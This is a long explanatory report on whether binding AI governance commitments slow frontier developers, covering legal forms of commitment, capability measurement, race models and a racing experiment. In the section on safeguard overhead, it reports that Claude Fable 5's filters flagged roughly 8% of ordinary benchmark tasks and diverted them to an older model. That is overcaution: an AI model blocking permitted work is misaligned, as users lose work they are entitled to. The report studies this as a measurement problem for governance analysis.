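# Do binding governance commitments slow AI developers down?

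## Binding commitments, development speed and how a slowdown is measured

In AI governance, a binding commitment is a limit on a developer's future choices that the developer cannot drop without a legal, contractual or serious reputational penalty. Developers here are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead, followed by Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms. A commitment might require a developer to pause training when a model becomes dangerous, give an outside body a say over releases, or rule out certain uses.

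Supporters want such limits because they think advanced AI could do great harm, and because they have little faith in promises that management can quietly withdraw under commercial pressure. The usual objection is that a developer that slows or limits itself while its rivals remain free to continue (unilateral restraint) may lose its lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. A common rule, which binds every competing developer equally, avoids most of that problem but is much harder to bring about. How much weight the objection deserves depends on whether commitments slow a developer down, and by how much.

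### How hard a commitment is to undo

Commitments come in several legal forms, which differ mainly in who has to agree before the developer can get out.

A published policy is the weakest form of commitment because the management that wrote it can rewrite it. In February 2026, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic replaced the promise to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy with nonbinding goals. The only penalty for such a change is damage to the company's reputation, and outsiders often lack the information to impose it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government, using 30 yes-or-no indicators and only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. On the promise to protect model weights (the learned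 numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A few of these companies hardly build models at all, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some may have done the work without disclosing it. Still, nobody can punish a company for breaking a promise without knowing whether it did, so many pledges of this sort are not binding.

Contracts are stronger commitments because a customer, investor or supplier of computing power can sue a developer that does something it promised them not to do. But the two parties can also agree to remove the clause, and the public usually has no say in that, even when the clause exists for its benefit.

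Corporate charters and trusts come above contracts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes an elaborate example. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. A special share gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. So this arrangement can also be overridden, though that takes many more people than changing a policy does.

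Law is the hardest commitment to undo because developers cannot release themselves from it. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which remains an exception. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and describes most risk management as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to write some practices into law. Ranking commitments by how hard they are to undo is only a rule of thumb, because the US government rescinded its executive order on AI, which had imposed mandatory requirements, while the weaker White House pledges stayed formally in place.

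A commitment in any of these forms may contain an escape clause, which lets the developer loosen the commitment, usually when rivals do not follow a similar one. The clause weakens the commitment, but the developer may have agreed to the commitment only because of it.

### What a commitment can constrain

The best-known kind is the conditional pause rule, a commitment to delay training or release if a model reaches a stated capability before stated safeguards are in place. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls such rules "if-then commitments". In its example, a model could guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer cannot do both,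 it waits. Companies can adopt such a rule voluntarily or regulators can enforce it. Below the threshold, the rule requires little beyond testing. But because tests are imprecise, developers may leave a buffer and act when a model comes near the threshold, so a pause can start before the model has the dangerous capability.

An external veto right lets a person or body outside management stop a training run, a release or a use. Towards AI's *TAI #209* recounts that the US government took Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. A limit on use leaves the model available but rules out some applications. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* describes a dispute over such a limit, in which the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails, Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

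Ideological restrictions limit research, staff or model outputs because of a political or moral doctrine rather than a measured hazard. For example, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". An audit duty obliges a company to let outsiders inspect its work but doesn't give them power to stop it. The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes this duty on very large online platforms, which must undergo an independent audit every year.

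### Four meanings of "slower"

Critics and defenders of commitments often mean different things by "slowing a developer down", which can refer to at least four quantities. Development speed is the rate at which a developer's best model improves, released or not. The speed of internal use is how quickly the developer puts a new model to work in its own research. The release date is when customers get the model, and the release delay is the time between the model being ready and its general availability. Commercial position covers revenue, customers and access to capital.

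A commitment can affect one of these without affecting the others. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields must apply for access to Mythos. This arrangement restricts who may use the full model but leaves the model itself unchanged. When Anthropic temporarily suspended access to the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers lost a service and the company presumably lost sales, but such a suspension does not in itself stop anyone from training the next model.

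Internal use matters more than it did a few years ago because AI now does part of the research. In 2026, staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If these estimates are even roughly right, a rule that kept a new model from the developer's own engineers for six weeks could slow development more than one that kept it from customers for as long.

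Commercial position also moves separately from technical progress. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, and treats this as a disappointment, in a quarter when the company struggled relative to OpenAI. METR's staff were on site at Anthropic for half of that quarter and found rapid technical progress.

### Where costs and gains arise

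A commitment slows development only if it takes away something development needs, most obviously computing power. A developer divides its chips among serving customers, safety work and making more capable models. Its research share is the fraction used to make more capable models. Safety tests and the programs that screen users' requests run on the same chips. A protective measure's safeguard overhead is the extra computing power or time it requires and any capability lost because of it.

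Developers can lose time even when they have plenty of chips. The Carnegie primer notes that some of the more informative tests, in which volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks resembling the steps of weapons production, take significant calendar time, and that most developers rely on quicker question sets instead. Decisions also take longer if a trustee or regulator has to approve a choice that a research manager used to make alone.

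Safeguards can also make a product less capable. When Fable 5's filters flagged a request, evaluators could either send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or count it as a failure. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, even though they tested economically useful work, not weapons or hacking. Testers could not test the unrestricted Mythos 5 for comparison because Anthropic had not released it publicly. A public model's low score may therefore reflect its filters rather than any loss in what the developer can build.

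Binding commitments act most slowly through their effects on staff and capital. Anthropic has said, in a passage the Carnegie primer quotes, that its security, red-teaming and interpretability teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have safeguards ready in time, and some of that money and talent could have gone to capabilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that the company warned investors of a political and regulatory reaction to its safety stance. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Both concern what might happen. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so it does not seem short of funds, although it had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing.

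Binding commitments can also speed a developer up. Fixing a flaw usually takes less work before release than after, and the Fable 5 episode may be an example. Towards AI cites a report that the National Security Agency judged some of the model's guardrails removable. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was, but stronger guardrails might have prevented the suspension. According to the Carnegie primer, commitments should also help with planning, since a company that forecasts when its models will cross a threshold can build the safeguards in advance without pausing development. Researchers who worry about AI may prefer to work for a developer that has made binding commitments, and cautious customers may trust it with more. The net effect on speed depends on whether these gains outweigh the delays, so commitments won't necessarily slow a developer down overall.

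### The missing comparison

To measure how much a commitment slowed Anthropic, one would have to compare it with a second Anthropic that had the same money, staff and chips but never made the commitment. This is the counterfactual problem, and comparisons with the obvious substitutes for that second company are misleading.

One way to estimate how fast a company would have moved without a commitment is to compare it with another company. In Wang and colleagues' scores, the top six places went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. Three of those six, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also built every model since GPT-4 in 2023 that set a record on the combined benchmark score kept by the research group Epoch AI. Rich companies at the front can afford both huge training runs and large safety teams, which is a likelier explanation for this overlap than that keeping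 promises makes a developer faster. Selection can also work in the opposite direction, since a company that expects to fall behind anyway loses little by promising to go slowly. In either case, companies that bind themselves differ from those that do not in ways that also affect speed.

The other stand-in is the same company at an earlier date. Anthropic dropped its pause promise in February 2026 and was moving about twice as fast by October, but METR dates the acceleration from late 2025, before that change, and attributes most of it to AI. Data that might settle such questions is also hard to get. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

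A commitment may also change nothing, because the company would have behaved the same way without it. This is partly why Wang and colleagues want companies to publish what they did about each commitment. Until companies do, researchers rely on experiments, case histories, mathematical models in which they can add or remove a commitment, and laws that applied to only some firms.

### Turning weeks into points

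Measuring a slowdown requires a scale for capability. The most convenient public one is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. Epoch AI draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four results per model. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models that took several of them, and fits one capability score to each model's results. According to Globaia, which charts the index, Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The units are arbitrary, so the scores are useful only for measuring how far apart models are.

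Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. That gives an exchange rate:

points lost = 14 × (weeks of development lost ÷ 52)

At the trend rate of 14 points a year, a six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points. The same rate can convert a gap in points into time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 in November 2026, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That five-point gap equals a little over four months of progress at the trend rate.

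How much 1.6 points matters depends on how close the race is. According to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for as long. In Epoch's data, 13 reasoning models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, one every seven and a half weeks on average, so six weeks is most of the time a record now stands.

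The conversion rests on strong assumptions. It treats progress as linear, and Epoch fitted the line only to models that led the index when they were released, so 14 points a year is the pace of the leading models as a group, not of any one company. A single developer's pace can also change considerably. In METR's figures for Anthropic, scores on the company's internal version of the index have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times if METR includes models from all developers. A company moving at twice the pace of the trend would lose 3.2 points in six weeks. The formula also assumes that all work stops during the lost weeks and that nobody makes up the time afterwards.

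A single model's score is too noisy to reveal a six-week loss. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is more than five months of progress at the trend rate, and a change of scoring method in November 2026 moved the scores of stronger models by about a point on average. Fable 5.2 landed about six points above the trend line, at the very edge of Epoch's projected range, but Bogaart and colleagues cautioned that it was just one data point.

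A gap in points can also misstate a developer's lead. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, placed a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index within weeks of Fable's release. OpenAI caught up sooner than the four months the gap implied, presumably because the newer model was already nearly ready. Hong also found that neither model met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees on real work tasks, so the index should not be treated as a measure of general usefulness.

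A developer can delay a release without losing any of these points. If it finishes a model in March, holds it for six weeks while testers check the safeguards, and has its researchers train the successor in the meantime, it loses no development time. But Epoch dates models by their release, so the public record will put the company about 1.6 points lower than it would otherwise have been, exactly as if it had lost six weeks of research. Only someone inside the company could tell the two cases apart. A sustained slowdown in development eventually looks different in the public record too, as the following figures illustrate for a developer that would otherwise gain 14 points a year.

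| Effect of the commitment | Shortfall in best internal model, after 1 year / 3 years | Shortfall in best public model, after 1 year / 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every release waits six weeks, development continues | 0 / 0 | 1.6 / 1.6 |
| Six weeks of development lost once | 1.6 / 1.6 | 1.6 / 1.6 |
| Development 10% slower throughout | 1.4 / 4.2 | 1.4 / 4.2 |

A fixed delay sets a developer back by a constant amount without changing its rate of progress, whereas a drain on computing power or staff lowers that rate, so the shortfall keeps growing. After about 14 months, a steady 10% slowdown sets a developer back further than a six-week pause does.

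## What models of technology races predict for a developer that binds itself

Economists can use models to make the missing comparison between a developer that binds itself and the same developer left free. They specify who competes, what each competitor chooses and what each stands to gain, then look for an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing its own choice alone. They can then bind one competitor, leave the others free and work out what changes. These models don't measure a real slowdown, because most of their numbers are assumed. They are more useful for showing which assumptions matter, and the most important is how rivals respond when a developer holds back.

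### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that most later work cites. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a losing team, where e, the "enmity" between teams, is how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

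In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. With n teams, each chooses

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or full precautions if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ at 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, both take full precautions and the danger disappears.

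Armstrong and colleagues let every team choose its safety level, but a short calculation extends their model to a team that binds itself. In the two-team case with full enmity, suppose one team commits to full safety before the other chooses. A rival with safety level s then wins with probability 1 − s²/2, so its expected payoff is s × (1 − s²/2), which is highest when s is about 0.82. The rival therefore becomes more careful, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The committed team's chance of winning falls from a half to a third, but the commitment is still worth making because its victories are now safe, which raises its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.33.

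The rival takes fewer shortcuts once the other team binds itself. In this model only the winner's carelessness does any harm, and the rival now wins two times out of three, so it is more likely to suffer the consequences of its own shortcuts and has less need of them.

### How far a slower developer falls behind

Armstrong and colleagues' race has no calendar, so it can't tell a developer how many months a commitment would cost. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds one. Gan follows three developers from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer's computing power doubles every six months, whatever the developer does. Each picks a fixed research share, puts 5% of its computing power into safety research and leaves the rest to customers. At a research share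 of 50%, the whole stretch takes 18 months. At any other share x it takes T months, where

e^(gT) = 1 + (x0/x)^0.5 × (e^(gT0) − 1)

Here x0 is 50%, T0 is 18 months, and g is ln 2 ÷ 12 per month, so a developer's research capacity doubles every year.

Suppose a commitment obliges one developer to halve the share of its computing that goes to research, to 25%. With these values, e^(gT0) is 2^1.5, or 2.83, so T = 12 × log₂(1 + √2 × 1.83) = 12 × log₂(3.59) = 22.1 months. The developer therefore arrives 4.1 months later than the 18 months it would have taken without the commitment.

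If research time were simply proportional to computing power, halving the developer's chips would double the 18 months to 36. Two features of Gan's model shorten the delay. Research has diminishing returns, so a developer with half the chips still works at 71% of the pace, which alone would cut the 36 months to about 25.5. Computing power also keeps growing, so the slower developer reaches each later stage with more chips than its rivals had at that stage. Growth alone would cut the total to about 23.4 months, and the two effects together cut it to 22.1. AI's contribution to AI research cancels out of the formula because both developers get the same help at the same level of capability.

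By this reckoning, small limits cause little delay. A safeguard that moved five percentage points of a developer's computing power out of research would delay it by about 18 days. Pauses cause less delay when they come early. A developer that stops capability research for six weeks at the very start finishes only about 15 days late, because it comes back to a larger stock of chips. The same pause just before the end delays it by the full six weeks. Conditional pause rules take effect when a model becomes dangerous, so they are more likely to cause late pauses and therefore longer delays.

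A four-month lag also means a large gap in capability, because progress in Gan's model accelerates. A developer at full speed covers the second half of the capability scale in the last three months. When the two unrestrained developers finish, the developer with a 25% research share has covered only 44% of the scale.

These estimates assume that the developer's computing power keeps growing at the same pace. A developer that slows down might earn and raise less money, and so buy fewer chips. If its computing power doubled every eight months instead of every six, the same halving of its research share would make it 6.9 months late.

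Gan converts months into commercial position by modeling a contest for market leadership, in which each developer's chance of winning depends on the developers' arrival dates. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^0.075, or about 1.08. The 0.075 is the contest sensitivity, which sets how much arriving early matters. A lag of 4.1 months multiplies the slower developer's odds against each rival by 0.73. If its two rivals have not changed their plans, its chance of winning is 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 1 + 1), about 27%, down from 33% when all three were level.

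These numbers describe a hypothetical scenario and are not estimates for any real company. Gan took the 18 months, the three developers and the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which offers them as judgments. The contest sensitivity was not measured either. Gan set it at the value that would make developers in the model want a 50% research share. Halving that sensitivity would leave the slower developer with a 30% chance of the prize, and doubling it would leave a 21% chance.

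### When rivals barely react

The 27% figure holds the rivals still. Whether they would really stay put depends on what each gains from speed. In Gan's model a catastrophe wipes out every developer's stake, and slower research gives safety research more time to catch up. With three identical developers racing, each accepts another month of delay only if that month would lower the cumulative danger (the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over the whole period) by at least

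N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%

where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ the contest sensitivity and π the prize's share of what the industry is worth at the end. The discount rate counts three times because one developer's slowing removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove together. The other term is the pull of the prize. Under a common rule everyone's chance of the prize stays the same, so a month of delay needs to lower the danger by only 0.25%.

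The prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points, but this is weak evidence about real markets because Gan chose the contest sensitivity to produce a fast race. The results also depend on the assumed danger. When Gan starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, the 8.3% falls to 1.7%, and the prize's share of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule falls from 65% to 44%, averaged over two accounting methods.

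In Gan's model, developers who race keep a 50% research share and run a 75% risk. The best common rule cuts the research share to 0.06%, which delays arrival from 18 months to 69 and lowers the risk to 6%. Few people would propose such a drastic cut. Gan also calculates the best common rule that delays arrival by at most a year, which sets the research share at 7.7% and leaves a 47% risk.

A developer that adopts such limits alone benefits much less from them. In the table below, the rivals' research shares and the risks come from Gan, while the lags and the chances of winning the prize follow from the formulas above.

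| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Lag behind rivals | Restrained developer's chance of the prize | Risk if one developer is restrained | Risk if all three are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 10 months | 19% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 14 months | 14% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 49 months | 1% | 57% | 6% |

Even when one developer almost stops, its rivals ease off only from 50% to 35%. The industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to every developer, and the developer that limited itself has effectively left the race.

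Rivals respond so weakly because one developer's restraint gives them reasons both to slow down and to speed up. Each rival's expected winnings rise, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. But each also faces a closer contest against fewer serious opponents, where a month counts for more. Gan shows that, for small limits, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times what a developer would be worth without it, where N is the number of developers, and speed up if it is worth less. With two developers, any prize is large enough to slow rivals down. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times as much. Gan assumes exactly three times, so in the baseline a small limit doesn't change rivals' speed. With five, the threshold is fifteen times, and it keeps rising as developers are added, so a small unilateral limit is more likely to make rivals speed up in a crowded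 field.

The result also depends on how Gan divides the danger among developers. Each of the three accounts for a third of it, even when one has almost stopped. If the two still racing each accounted for half, they would slow to a research share of 11%, which is what Gan finds for an industry of two.

In Gan's model, requiring developers to devote more computing power to safety can speed up the race. When every developer must put 25% of its computing power into safety research, racing developers raise their research share from 50% to 75%, because safer research makes speed less dangerous. By the arrival formula, they finish in just under 16 months instead of 18. The risk falls to 53.6%, but it would be 4.1% if a common rule also set their speed. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety without limiting speed, will not slow the race.

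This is the least convincing part of the model. A developer that puts 25% of its computing power into safety and 75% into research has nothing left for customers. Gan's model allows this because revenue from customers does not enter a developer's payoff, but a company that depends on that revenue could not do it. A milder version, with a 10% safety share, is easier to believe. The research share then rises to about 59%, and customers still get the remaining 31%.

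### When restraint is worth copying

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about commitments in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three teach, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave them all better off.

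The two-team calculation from *Racing to the Precipice* gives the same result, presumably for a similar reason. A developer whose opponent has slowed can take more care with less risk of losing, and its care matters more because it is more likely to win. Gan's rivals lack that second motive. In Gan's model, every developer's research adds to the danger whether or not that developer wins, so a rival's own research is just as dangerous after an opponent slows. Much of the disagreement about whether rivals would follow comes from this difference in how the models treat risk. One developer's restraint encourages care in the likely winner if catastrophe depends on how careful the winner was, but that encouragement mostly disappears if the danger is the sum of everyone's risks.

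Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' own model becomes less optimistic as the number of firms grows, because each firm shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

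*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models an extreme case. Two players decide when to deploy, the first to do so gains nearly everything, and a disaster ruins both no matter who caused it. Because a player would suffer the same harm from a disaster whether it went first or second, that harm cancels out when it compares the two. In this model, the threat of disaster therefore does nothing to slow the race, however severe the disaster would be, and a player that bound itself to wait would let its rival take the gains.

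That conclusion depends on waiting being pointless. Tan more or less assumes this, since the opponent accelerates by default and holding back does not make disaster less likely. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable once the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The models differ mainly in whether a rival might still hold back, which is what a developer considering a commitment wants to know.

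Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, derive the rival's behaviour instead of assuming it. In their model, two developers can each change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate g, measured as a fraction of the top development speed. Danger arises only when the leading developer's capabilities exceed safety knowledge, and the trailing developer adds none. Slowing down therefore reduces danger only a little if a rival is about to overtake, but a great deal if the rival slows too.

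Profits in this model grow at a rate α with a developer's own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. A developer that drops from full speed to the safe pace on its own gives up (1 − g) × α in profit growth. If both slow down, each gives up only (1 − g) × (α − β), because each is spared the other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two costs with the danger of racing, expressed as a single rate:

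- Below the cost of slowing together, both developers race, and lasting restraint from a level start is impossible.
- Between the two costs, racing and pacing (keeping level with safety) are both equilibria, and each developer does what it expects the other to do.
- Above the cost of slowing alone, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not.

In the middle range, a commitment could change the outcome by changing what the rival expects. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, the two costs are 0.5 and 1.0 and the danger is 0.9. A developer with a small lead can race at once, which is worth 0.345 per unit of its current profits, or slow to the safe pace and let its rival draw level. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader goes back to racing too and ends up with 0.340, about 1.5% less than if it had raced at once. If the rival also slows to the safe pace, the same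 formulas give the leader 0.370, about 7% more. Slowing down therefore has the higher expected payoff if the leader thinks the chance that its rival will follow is more than about one in six.

The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows how an escape clause limits the leader's losses. The leader loses little because it can start racing again if its rival doesn't follow. Without an escape clause, it would lose more in that case, though the commitment might also do more to persuade the rival that slowing down is safe.

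### Whether rivals can see the restraint

A rival can only follow a slowdown that it knows about. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which stopping is permanent, which makes it the purest kind of binding commitment. The danger again comes from the leading developer's progress. At first the extra profit from continuing outweighs the danger, so if one developer stops, the other sees this and carries on to whatever stopping point suits it best. Later the danger grows until a developer would rather stop even if its rival stood still. From then on, if each can see immediately what the other does, whoever stops can be sure that the other will stop too, and neither goes any further. A developer whose permanent commitment takes effect too early therefore gives up the lead without restraining its rival.

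The argument weakens when a developer is slow to learn that its rival has stopped. Until it finds out, the rival falls behind and the danger keeps growing. If finding out takes long enough on average, there is an equilibrium in which neither developer ever stops and disaster is certain. If it takes less time, both eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh also let each developer suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, developers may stop immediately or race to the end. Here faster detection can at first do harm, because developers lose little by waiting for their rival to stop first.

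Hidden models cause a similar problem in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. If rivals learn about a model only when it is deployed, its developer can race in secret during the lag between building and deploying it, and gain a lead before anyone reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual restraint fails at low levels of danger however short the lag, survives at intermediate levels only if the lag is short enough, and can survive at high levels however long the lag. They suggest that developers could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR. Anthropic's redactions to METR's 2026 review suggest that a developer may be reluctant to reveal that much.

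*Racing to the Precipice* seems to point the other way, since more information makes that race more dangerous. With two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's capability is public. But in that model, teams learn about capability before making a single choice, and a team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers see what their rivals are doing and can respond. A developer that wants its restraint copied would therefore do best to prove that it has slowed down while revealing as little as possible about how far ahead or behind it is. An evaluator would find it hard to report the slowdown without also revealing the developer's position.

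### Pledges with penalties

None of these models specifies what makes a developer keep a commitment. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, study pledges that developers can decline to make but are penalized for breaking. Pairs of developers race each other over many rounds. A developer that ignores safety incurs no costs for doing so and moves faster, by half in the main example, but risks losing everything. Developers that do badly copy those that do well, so successful strategies spread.

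At that speed advantage, safe behaviour spreads without any help if the risk is above about 78%. If the risk is below 33%, cutting corners benefits the group as well as the individual developer. Between those levels, developers cut corners although all of them would do better if nobody did.

Punishing every unsafe developer helps when the risk is in the middle range but suppresses worthwhile risk-taking when it is low. Han and colleagues' pledge takes effect only if both developers sign it. It slows down developers who sign and then cheat, but doesn't restrict those who refuse to sign. When the risk is low, most developers refuse and take the risk. In the lower part of the middle range, the winning strategy is to sign, keep the pledge, punish cheats, and cut corners on safety against any rival that won't sign.

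This is in effect a binding commitment with an escape clause that protects the developer from exploitation. Gan's restrained developer has no such protection, because it keeps to its limit whatever its rivals do, and this puts it at a disadvantage in the race.

If punishing a violator slows the punisher as much as the violator, some developers sign a commitment and break it anyway. Han and colleagues suggest that reputational damage could serve as the penalty instead, but in their model a penalty works by slowing the violator's development, which reputational damage might not do. They also assume that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If it could also harm others, leaving developers that refuse to sign unpunished would look much less attractive.

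Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, gets a similar result for promises about release dates. In the model, each of two developers gains from releasing first, so both release earlier than they would like. If each can announce an earliest release date, and rivals can see and punish a breach, both can release later and earn more. Without that enforcement, the announcements have no effect. The agreement is harder to sustain when releasing first is worth more.

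### Waiting periods before release

Qi also argues that mandatory release delays backfire, which would matter a great deal for rules that require a review before release. In the model, a system's quality improves as its developer works on it, and better systems are safer. The rule requires a developer to declare its system finished, then wait a fixed period without changing it. Qi concludes that developers, still in a hurry to be first, will declare earlier by exactly the length of the wait. In the baseline example, both developers would release at time 0.38 without the rule, when quality has reached 32% of its maximum. With a waiting period half that long, they would declare at 0.19 and still release at 0.38, but with quality at 17% of its maximum.

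This does not follow from Qi's payoffs. A wait of the same length for both developers delays all their earnings equally, so it reduces every possible payoff by the same percentage and doesn't change whether declaring now is better than declaring later. On those payoffs, both developers would still declare at 0.38 and would release a system of the same quality 0.19 later, which is the effect on timing that regulators intended. Developers would declare early only if something else rewarded them for it, such as a fixed date by which they had to be on the market.

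Qi acknowledges that the result depends on freezing the system during the wait. If developers can keep improving it, a delay raises quality in Qi's model too. Each developer in the model builds only one system, so even a correct version of the result would apply to the quality of what customers get, not to development speed.

A developer that has bound itself to wait gets to learn from its rivals' experience. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing firms sometimes deploy too late instead of too early, because each would like to learn from the other first. These lessons are worth most when being first matters little.

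## Experiments on racing behaviour and on the overhead of safeguards

Models of AI races rest on assumptions about how rivals respond to restraint and how much precautions slow development. Researchers have tested the first assumption by paying volunteers to play a simplified race, and the second by running the same AI model with and without a safeguard. The second kind of experiment comes closer to the missing comparison, between a developer with and without binding commitments, because the two versions of the AI model differ only in the safeguard.

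### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 of the 471 people they recruited online. Each person ran a company in a race against a company run by a stranger. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Each player earned 1 credit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end won 100 credits, worth £2, and companies that tied split the prize.

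Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out all their earnings. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Under these payoffs, a player who commits to Safe unconditionally can lose heavily. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 credits each. If one of them switches to Unsafe for one round, that player takes the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, the switch carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the switcher's expected earnings rise to about 99 credits and the other player's fall to 8.6.

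Players chose Unsafe often at every level of risk, averaging 64% of the time after the first round in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players' willingness to gamble would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, after players had not behaved as the researchers' model predicted.

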